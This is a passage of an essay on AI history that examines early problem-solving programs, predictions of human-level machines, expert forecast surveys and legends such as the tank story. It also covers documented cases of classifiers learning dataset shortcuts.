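This is the runaway search that Newell and Simon thought intelligence must avert. If a solver has *b* choices at each step and a solution takes *d* steps, there are *b^d* sequences to consider. With ten choices at each step, five steps give 100,000 sequences. Twenty steps give 10²⁰, and a computer that checked a million sequences a second would need about three million years to check them all. A good rule of thumb postpones this explosion but doesn't prevent it. If the rule leaves only two choices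 worth trying at each step, the same computer can check every twenty-step sequence in about a second, but forty steps take nearly thirteen days.

GPS's rule of thumb was to reduce the differences between its current state and the goal, and this was enough for small puzzles. Lighthill accepted that knowledge of a particular problem could limit the combinatorial explosion. But people had supplied that knowledge in the successes he examined, which he took as a reason to doubt that a general-purpose machine was feasible.

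McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the field and cited authors but not particular papers. McCarthy objected mainly to how Lighthill divided the subject into useful automation, the study of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted of building robots. This division left no place for what McCarthy considered the field's central work, the study of problem-solving itself, whether people, animals or machines do it.

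McCarthy answered that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and the early documents support him. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal notes that trying every possible answer in order is inefficient and calls for a theory of how large a calculation must be. Ray Solomonoff's notes from the workshop record McCarthy's view that speeding up the search was the only real problem. But this early recognition did not answer the criticism that the problem was still unsolved in 1973.

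Lighthill was less convincing when he supposed that the knowledge must come from people. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of three board games and mastered them by playing against itself, learning which moves deserved attention. But board games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a machine can't generate its own practice as easily where these are missing.

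### What the name claimed

The program's name drew a separate criticism. In a 1976 newsletter article that Dr. Dobb's later summarised, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming part of a program after the ability its author hopes it has. A programmer who labels a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program is supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the routine G0034 instead, then seeing whether the programmer could persuade anyone that it understood something.

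GPS was one of McDermott's examples. He thought its name had caused needless excitement and that "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better. That name describes how GPS worked. The states of a problem form a network, with operators as the links, and GPS searched it by looking at features of the current state that differed from the goal, without information about the whole network.

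The original name can be defended. Simon and Newell described a strategy of comparing programs for different tasks to find the components they shared. Those components would be the ones belonging to general intelligence, so in that sense "general" described part of the program. The word also expressed an ambition in psychology. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* says that after these early programs Newell concentrated on the limitations that kept them from becoming "a wholly general theory of the mind".

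In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps the fairest assessment of GPS, McCarthy (1986) credited it with being the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from any particular subject. He thought it failed as a general problem solver because most problems don't consist of transforming one expression into another by fixed rules, and because most of the knowledge people use can't easily be written as such rules. He had chosen generality as the topic of a 1971 lecture but couldn't get his thoughts into publishable form. Fifteen years later he judged the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". One symptom was that programmers often had to rewrite a whole program to make a small addition to what it was meant to do.

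O'Reilly's *GPS*, a textbook chapter, describes the original vision as one program that could solve any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem". Newell, Shaw and Simon had built a method that stayed the same from task to task, but someone first had to put each problem into the required form. That step is easy to overlook, and it was most of the work. The word "general" described the method accurately, but a buyer or a journalist could learn almost nothing from it about what the program could do on its own.

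### Knowledge in place of breadth

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, concluded instead that if people had to supply knowledge of each task anyway, they could supply a great deal of it for one valuable task. From 1965, he and colleagues at Stanford built DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings. Its search was manageable because chemists had specified which structures to rule out.

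In the 1970s, another Stanford group built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred rules taken from specialists. In a 1979 trial on ten cases of meningitis, outside experts rated 65 per cent of its prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. No version of GPS had come near professional skill at any task that mattered outside the laboratory.

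Programs of this kind became known as expert systems, and they still separated the method from the subject, as GPS had. When the Stanford group removed the medical rules from MYCIN, they were left with a reasoning program that could take rules on another subject, and colleagues used it to interpret tests of lung function. But nearly all the skill was now in the rules, so the programs had little ability beyond what the rules covered. McCarthy observed in 1984 that MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient might have died of dehydration, which MYCIN had no rules about.

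## Early predictions of human-level machines and how they were reported

The researchers who wrote the first problem-solving programs predicted when machines would match people. Their forecasts failed, and critics have quoted them ever since as proof that AI experts can't judge the pace of their own field. Some were as wrong as their reputation suggests. Others are quoted with the wrong date or without the sentences that followed, and a journalist may have invented the most famous one.

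### Four predictions for 1967

The best-known set comes from an after-dinner speech that Herbert Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the text, which they had written together. Simon told his audience of management scientists that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He put no date on that broad claim. The dates belonged to four narrower predictions, all for the next ten years:

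- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the list but cuts the last prediction off after "qualitative statements". The shortened version predicts almost nothing, since psychologists had always made qualitative statements.

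None of the four predictions came true by the end of 1967. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. Strictly speaking, the computer didn't become champion, because Kasparov's title wasn't at stake.

When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on how much of the work the computer had to do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, but they had devised the proof themselves. The Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, is a better candidate. William McCune's program EQP proved it in 1996, although people had posed the question and few outside the specialty would have called it important. By late 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that leading mathematicians had failed to settle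 for decades, and those results are important by any reasonable standard.

When Simon made his prediction about music, he already knew of a computer at the University of Illinois that composed, and a judge he trusted had found the results interesting. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard one piece by Bach and two in his style, one by a music professor and one by David Cope's program EMI. The audience thought EMI's piece was the real Bach. No panel of critics ever judged the music, but if ordinary listeners can stand in for critics, then on this evidence the prediction came true in the 1990s.

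The prediction about psychology has not come true. Most theories in the subject are still verbal descriptions or statistical relationships, although many psychologists build computer models of memory or attention, and the idea that the mind processes information became very influential.

### Simon, Minsky and a disputed quotation

Simon also famously predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite the prediction from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, which would put the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which would put the deadline at 1980.

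Muehlhauser also points out that Simon went on to say people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of open-ended problem-solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level machines.

But Simon's argument about jobs doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing one, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Similarly, Simon could believe both that machines would be able to do every job and that people would go on doing some of them. The context shows that he didn't expect mass unemployment, but his technical forecast was still wrong.

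Marvin Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that period ended in the 1990s, when computers could play chess very well but couldn't discuss a children's story.

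The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, guessed in 1962 that a machine capable of transforming science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his date back to 1994, give or take ten years, this time for an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. In the quotation, Minsky said the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that a few months later it would be a genius. According to Muehlhauser, two histories of AI report that Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a rebuttal, and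 in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called it "made up".

There are good reasons to distrust Darrach. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Bertram Raphael, who worked on it, said the team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything.

Minsky's account has a weakness too, because it rests on his memory. In the same interview, he said he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years to build. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, and he didn't find a copy of the rebuttal. The 1967 forecast can serve as an example of Minsky's optimism because he wrote it himself.

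### The perceptron in the newspapers

Journalists were exaggerating what computers could do before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, and specialists encouraged them. Edmund Berkeley, who worked with early computers, called his popular book of 1949 *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. In January 1950 the cover of *Time* magazine showed Harvard's Mark III, a large calculator for the US Navy, drawn with an eye and hands, along with the question "Can man build a superman?"

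Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron is an especially well-documented case. Rosenblatt was a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. His perceptron was a network of simple units loosely modelled on the brain. Units gave stronger signals after they had been active, so the network could learn to sort images.

On 8 July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which was funding Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, expected the machine one day to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and know that it existed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the newspaper ran a follow-up five days later headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt's claim that people could build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line.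 In the *Times*, he said only that this was possible "in principle".

The demonstration behind the first report was much more modest. The perceptron didn't yet exist as a machine, so an IBM 704 computer simulated it. After about fifty trials, the simulation had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

Rosenblatt later blamed the newspapers. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he compared them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited a headline from Oklahoma, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". He insisted that the perceptron was first of all a model of the brain, though other people were free to use it for artificial intelligence.

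Rosenblatt had been less careful in 1958. That summer he wrote in his laboratory's magazine that a machine able to perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" would soon exist (Rosenblatt, 1958). In July, the Navy's Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) used the same phrase and described the concept as already demonstrated and proven, although the pilot model was still about a year from completion.

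The results in the magazine article don't support that phrase. Rosenblatt calculated that after a small perceptron had seen 100 squares and 100 circles, with an experimenter forcing the correct response to each, it would correctly classify a figure it had seen before 92 per cent of the time and a new one 85 per cent of the time. This was real generalisation from examples, but it required human training. Without an experimenter, the early version eventually gave the same response to everything it saw. The project still aimed to build a system that could form its own categories.

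*Perceptron*, a 2025 book about the machine, blames its financial backers, the press and its inventor for overselling it. The documents from 1958 support this, since reporters took some of their most extravagant claims from the Navy and Rosenblatt. But some of his technical expectations were sound. He thought networks of this kind could learn to recognise letters, faces in profile and speech, and much larger ones eventually did.

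### Two summer projects

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop predicted that ten people working for two months could make a "significant advance" on one or more of the problems it listed. This was ambitious, given how hard those problems were, but nobody promised a finished machine. The story that the founders of AI expected to build a thinking machine that summer therefore exaggerates their confidence.

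According to Muehlhauser, McCarthy said at a conference in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than the organisers had thought. The workshop also never became the joint effort they had planned, because most participants came for only part of the summer.

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) was a plan to use a laboratory's summer workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build "a significant part of a visual system". Papert chose the task partly because he could divide it among them. He assigned pieces of the program to eleven named people, including Gerald Sussman, who also coordinated the meetings. This plan was narrower than the one in the second story, in which MIT researchers thought computer vision so easy that they gave it to an undergraduate as a summer job.

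Papert set these goals:

- In July, the system would analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that didn't overlap, with plain faces and a plain background.
- In August, it would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and to more complex backgrounds. Tools and cups would come next.
- The final goal was to name the objects in a picture by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones.

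Papert's July goal was a sensible exercise, but his August goals were far too ambitious, even though he tried to make the problem manageable by starting with toy blocks. Programs didn't reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

*50 years of computer vision* (Turk, 2016), a message to a university mailing list, credits Minsky with part of the correction. He had told a class that the group was less naive than the legend suggests. According to that account, Sussman was indeed an undergraduate, and the laboratory put him in charge to bring in fresh ideas. The account is second-hand, but it agrees with Papert's memo. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, another of the eleven, later commented on *Summer Vision Programs*, a memo that seems to describe the code he wrote for the project. He did not remember the memo and called it "of no technical interest".

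### Have experts always been too optimistic?

Simon and Minsky were only two of the people working on AI, and most early papers in the field gave no dates for human-level machines. Muehlhauser points out that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to publish a forecast.

Some researchers publicly expressed doubts. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky urged John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to expect more of computers. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and asked whether he would live long enough to see Minsky's predictions tested.

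The earliest known survey of experts dates from 1972, and the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the results the following year. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 per cent answered within 20 years, 32 per cent between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent more than 50 years. Nearly three-quarters therefore thought it would take longer than Simon had predicted. Most respondents were still too optimistic, because the first two groups expected it by 2022 and few people would say that computers had reached that level by then.

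Armstrong and Sotala, of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case against relying on expert predictions of AI. They analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. The experts' predictions also looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often chose a date 15 to 25 years away.

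But their collection was a poor sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser classified 65 forecasts from a later version of it and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and 23 by people the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The analysis gives good reason to distrust people who volunteer a date, but it is weaker evidence about AI researchers in general.

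Researchers became more cautious after the early failures. The search used to compile the collection found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that human-level AI would take five to 500 years and would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about the commercial promise of expert systems, not human-level machines. Even then, at a panel held by senior researchers in 1984, Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could cause an "AI Winter".

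Experts have sometimes been too pessimistic about AI as well. Levermore (2023) compared AI's progress with researchers' forecasts from a 2016 survey. In his judgement, AI had moved faster than they expected in writing text and computer code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics. The most prominent pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s were too optimistic, as were a majority of Michie's respondents, though to a lesser degree.

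### How the wording changes the date

Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

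Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for full automation of labour to the time businesses need to deploy the technology. But Grace and colleagues had told respondents to both questions to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too. Respondents who read the questions literally should therefore have given much the same date for both.

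The 69-year gap therefore probably reflects how people respond to the wording. "Every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" may bring to mind surgeons, plumbers and judges. The gap is also much larger than the change since the previous survey, in 2022. The median for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out.

Two forecasts from 2026 seem even further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its own dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026).

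| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 (median) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster), assuming it happens this century |
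| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The AI Futures Project's date is for a single occupation, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about all mainly non-physical occupations, so a few that are hard to automate could delay its milestone by decades. The institute's panel also answered in April and May, about half a year before the AI Futures Project published.

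The last row of the table is harder to explain by differences in definition. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is roughly as demanding as beating very good professionals in every desk job, yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds before 2028. The two groups' dates for this milestone are about twenty years apart because they disagree about how fast AI will advance, and a shared definition wouldn't change that. Sarma and colleagues found similar disagreement on a smaller scale, with very different dates coming from people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

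## The tank story and other legends about machine error

The *Life* quotation that Minsky disowned is one of several doubtful stories in the history of AI. The most popular is about a neural network, a learning program of the same kind as Rosenblatt's perceptron. The US Army supposedly trained it to find tanks, but it learned to recognise the weather instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, told what is now the usual version of the story in 2008. In his version, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half without a mistake. But when the Pentagon tried it on different photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloud from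 sunshine. Yudkowsky added that he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true.

### The search for a source

The independent writer Gwern Branwen collected more than twenty versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that almost every detail differs between them.

| Version | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned instead | How the mistake came out |
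|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, Dreyfus and Dreyfus | Woods with and without tanks | Sunny days (tanks) from cloudy days | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| 2002, a university lecture | Friendly and enemy tanks in the 1991 Gulf War | Clear publicity photographs from fuzzy spy photographs | In a field test, unmanned tanks shot at everything or nothing |
| 2007, a statistics textbook | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Sunny Arizona from the grey steppes | A demonstration for the military went wrong |
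| 2008, Yudkowsky | Forest with and without tanks | Cloudy days (tanks) from sunny days | The Pentagon ran its own tests |
| 2011, Marvin Minsky | Forest with and without tanks | Two rolls of film that someone had developed differently | The researchers noticed within hours |
| 2012, a beginner's guide to AI | Scenes with and without tanks | Morning shadows from afternoon shadows | The network answered "tank" when a sand dune hid the tank completely |

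The earliest printed version in the collection is by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. In a 1992 article, they introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus used almost the same passage in a book that year but, as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), left out the words "the legend of", so readers had no warning that the story might be untrue. Neither text cites a source, and the story isn't in the 1972 edition of the book.

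In February 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky to say that the story came from him. He wrote that about half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He stood up afterwards and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He doesn't mention anyone checking whether he was right.

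Gwern thinks the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963 to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Their 1964 paper reports no failure like the one in the story. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had "worked well enough in practice" that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The group also processed its images to pick out edges and remove overall brightness, which would have made it hard for the system to rely on the weather.

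Gwern uses this evidence to reconstruct how the legend grew. Someone in the audience repeated Fredkin's question as if it were a finding. Kanal and Randall couldn't publish a reply because their results were secret. Later tellers invented an explanation for the difference in brightness and a scene in which the Army discovered it. Dreyfus's version then spread around the world.

The email, the 1964 paper, Kanal's recollection and the conflicting versions are on record, but the links between them are inferred. Nobody has shown that Fredkin heard Kanal and Randall's talk, or that anyone in the room retold his question as fact. Fredkin did not mention anyone confirming his suspicion, and Gwern infers that no one did, because a man so well connected would have heard about it. That inference is reasonable but far from conclusive.

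Other groups were doing similar work at the time. *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), a memo the CIA has since released, describes briefings on two learning machines that could help interpret reconnaissance photographs. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a contractor's report, covers tests in which a learning program had to tell "tanks" from background, though these may have been storage tanks, since most of the images didn't show military targets. Fredkin could have heard a talk about another project, and one of those projects could have failed without anyone publishing the failure.

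Even so, no one has produced a report, a date or a witness for the failure itself. The story also has many features of an urban legend, including a neat moral, a respected institution, and tellers who heard it from someone else. It is most likely a legend, and Gwern's account of its origin is a plausible guess.

### Memorising the photographs or reading the weather

The researchers in Yudkowsky's version kept back half of their photographs for testing, as designers of a learning system should, but the test still misled them. Suppose they train three networks on 50 photographs of tanks and 50 of forest, and each network learns something different. The table shows how many photographs out of 100 each would classify correctly.

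| What the network has learned | Training photographs | Photographs held back from the same collection | New photographs in mixed weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual training photographs | 100 | About 50 | About 50 |
| "Cloudy means tank" | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| What tanks look like | Close to 100 | Close to 100 | Close to 100 |

The first network has overfitted, so the held-back photographs expose it immediately.

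The held-back photographs can't show that the second network learned the weather, because they come from the same collection, in which tanks and clouds always go together. Shuffling the 200 photographs again or holding back more of them wouldn't help. The researchers need photographs in which the weather varies independently of the tanks. If half of the 50 new tank photographs and half of the 50 new forest photographs are cloudy, the weather rule gets 25 right in each group. If the new tank photographs are all sunny and the new forest photographs are all cloudy, it gets all 100 wrong.

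This second problem is dataset bias, in which a feature predicts the right answer in the collected data but not in the world. Researchers say that a system relying on such a feature has learned a shortcut. Some tellers of the tank story confuse the two problems. In their versions, the network fails on the photographs held back at the start, which suggests overfitting, yet they blame the weather.

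An imperfect shortcut can still mislead. If four out of five tank photographs were cloudy and four out of five forest photographs were sunny, the weather rule would classify 80 percent of the held-back photographs correctly. A network that had learned to recognise tanks but got only 75 percent right would look worse.

### Hospitals, insects and newsgroups

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence that this happens in practice. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on chest X-rays. The study's 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2 per cent were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

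The researchers scored each network by the chance that it would rate a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect network would score 1. A network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the higher score came from recognising the hospital. A rule that rated every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital could not help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

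A separate network easily recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, misidentifying only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the pneumonia rates. They put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5 per cent of patients overall had pneumonia.

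| Pneumonia rate in the training group | Score on new images from the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai, 0.1 per cent at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A developer who tested only at the original hospitals would have chosen the second network, although it apparently did worse in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

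These failures were milder than the one in the tank story. Every network did better than chance in Indiana, and the one trained on all the data from both hospitals scored higher there than networks trained on data from only one. Its main fault was that its score of 0.931 overstated how well it would work elsewhere.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined a design closer to the one in the legend. Several published systems for detecting COVID-19 had learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so they could use any difference between the sources to tell positive from negative. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design, taking positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and negative ones from the NIH's collection of 112,120. The resulting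 networks did well on held-back images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues altered the images to find out what the networks relied on. When they moved a left-or-right marker from a positive X-ray to a negative one, the network gave the second patient a higher score for COVID-19. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture had the same effect. The networks had probably also learned something about the disease, since they sometimes relied on the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the performance to real signs of illness.

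They also found that testing a network on images from another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish collection too, so relying on it would also raise a network's score there. More careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

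The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, quoted by Gwern, has described a mistake that closely resembles the legend. His team wanted a program to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The program did surprisingly well, but when the team mapped which parts of each image it used, they found that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich gives no scores, but he was admitting his own mistake, which makes his account more credible than one about an unnamed army laboratory.

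*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) describes a program trained to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The posts came from a collection of internet discussion group messages that researchers often use for this task. Their headers and authors' names reveal the group without any need to understand the message. The program correctly classified 94.0 per cent of posts held back from training, but only 57.3 per cent of a new set of web pages on the same two subjects, where guessing would get about 50 per cent.

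Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a version after removing many of the misleading clues. It scored 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Anyone relying on the usual test would therefore have chosen the wrong program. They note that many researchers had unknowingly published programs that depended on such clues.

### The husky and the wolf

Another famous example comes from the same paper, in which a program learns to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow. People often present this result as an accident. Gwern cites, for example, a 2017 article whose author recalled a neural network that had learned the wrong lesson because the wolves in its pictures stood on snow and the dogs on grass.

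Ribeiro and colleagues state in their paper that they made the program bad on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the program predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

To find out whether people would notice, they showed ten of the program's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two wrong ones were for photographs of a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs again with the parts that had determined each answer highlighted.

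| Students, out of 27 | Before seeing the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the program to work in the real world | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 | 25 |

The explanations seem to have helped a great deal, though no comparison group answered the questions twice without them, and being asked again may have made some students more suspicious. The experiment is good evidence that trained people can overlook a shortcut. It didn't test how often programs learn shortcuts from ordinary data, although people who retell it as an accident use it as evidence of that.

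### Shortcuts in current models

A modern network is unlikely to make the exact mistake in the tank story. Gwern explains that developers usually standardise the brightness of their images and train on brightened, darkened, cropped and flipped copies, so that overall brightness is no longer a useful clue. They also tend to start from a network already trained on a million or more varied pictures. Gwern regards dataset bias as real but seldom ruinous, and cites a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros. In one of their tests, a program's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57 per cent to 36 per cent when they tried it on a different collection of photographs, a large loss that still didn't make the program useless.

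Subtler shortcuts are still common. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reports tests of 194 publicly available models that learn from pictures paired with text, across 16 model families and 24 training datasets. The shortcuts include relying on a picture's background, on objects that often appear together, and on people's demographic characteristics. Larger models did not solve the problem. Companies use such models for image search and content moderation, so a shortcut can affect the people who use those services.

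Nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a model has learned. Most methods for finding them start with a task and look for groups of images on which the model does badly. Many image collections have no right answers to score a model against, so *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a way to search without choosing a task first.

### The spirit is willing

In one legend about machine translation, a computer translates the Biblical saying "The spirit is willing, but the flesh is weak" into Russian and then back into English, and the result is "The vodka is good but the meat is rotten". In a similar story, "Out of sight, out of mind" comes back as "Invisible idiot".

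In *"The whisky was invisible", or Persistent myths of MT* (1995), John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, looked for the source of both stories. He thought many recent versions went back to an August 1962 article in *Harper's Magazine*. Its author got the story from an architect, who attributed it to President Eisenhower's interpreter. The interpreter had been talking about unnamed engineers. In that version, the liquor was "holding out all right" but the meat had spoiled.

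Hutchins found no evidence that such a system existed. American researchers at the time were working on translating from Russian, mostly technical and military documents, and had little reason to build a machine that translated into Russian. The mistakes are also implausible. A crude dictionary program might turn "flesh" into "meat", but it is hard to see how it would turn "willing" into "holding out".

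The joke was also older than the article. Hutchins found it in a British journal from 1958, under the heading "Apocryphal". At a London lecture on computers in 1956, an audience member called E. H. Ullrich complained about bad translations in prewar Paris newspapers. He suggested that machines might supply amusing ones, such as "the ghost wills but the meat is feeble". Hutchins thought Ullrich might have started the legend by accident.

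Readers of the language blog Languagehat have traced the joke to a time before computers. In the comments on *Elborg Forster on Translation*, one reader quotes a September 1902 *Los Angeles Times* story about foreign students. A young German had translated the saying as "The ghost is willing, but the meat is not able", and a Filipino student had turned "Out of sight, out of mind" into "The invisible is insane". The same reader found the mistranslation about the ghost and the meat in a book from 1884, which attributes it to a German girl, and in publications from 1892 and 1893, which attribute it to a German professor and a German student.

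The joke makes more sense with German speakers, because *Geist* means both "ghost" and "spirit", and *Fleisch* means both "flesh" and "meat". Another reader pointed out that the Russian word for "spirit" in this sense doesn't also mean alcohol, so the vodka is hard to explain as a translation error. People had been telling the joke about foreigners for at least seventy years before they told it about computers. This history is much better documented in print than that of the tank story, where the step from Fredkin's question to the legend is guesswork.

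### Whether to keep telling them

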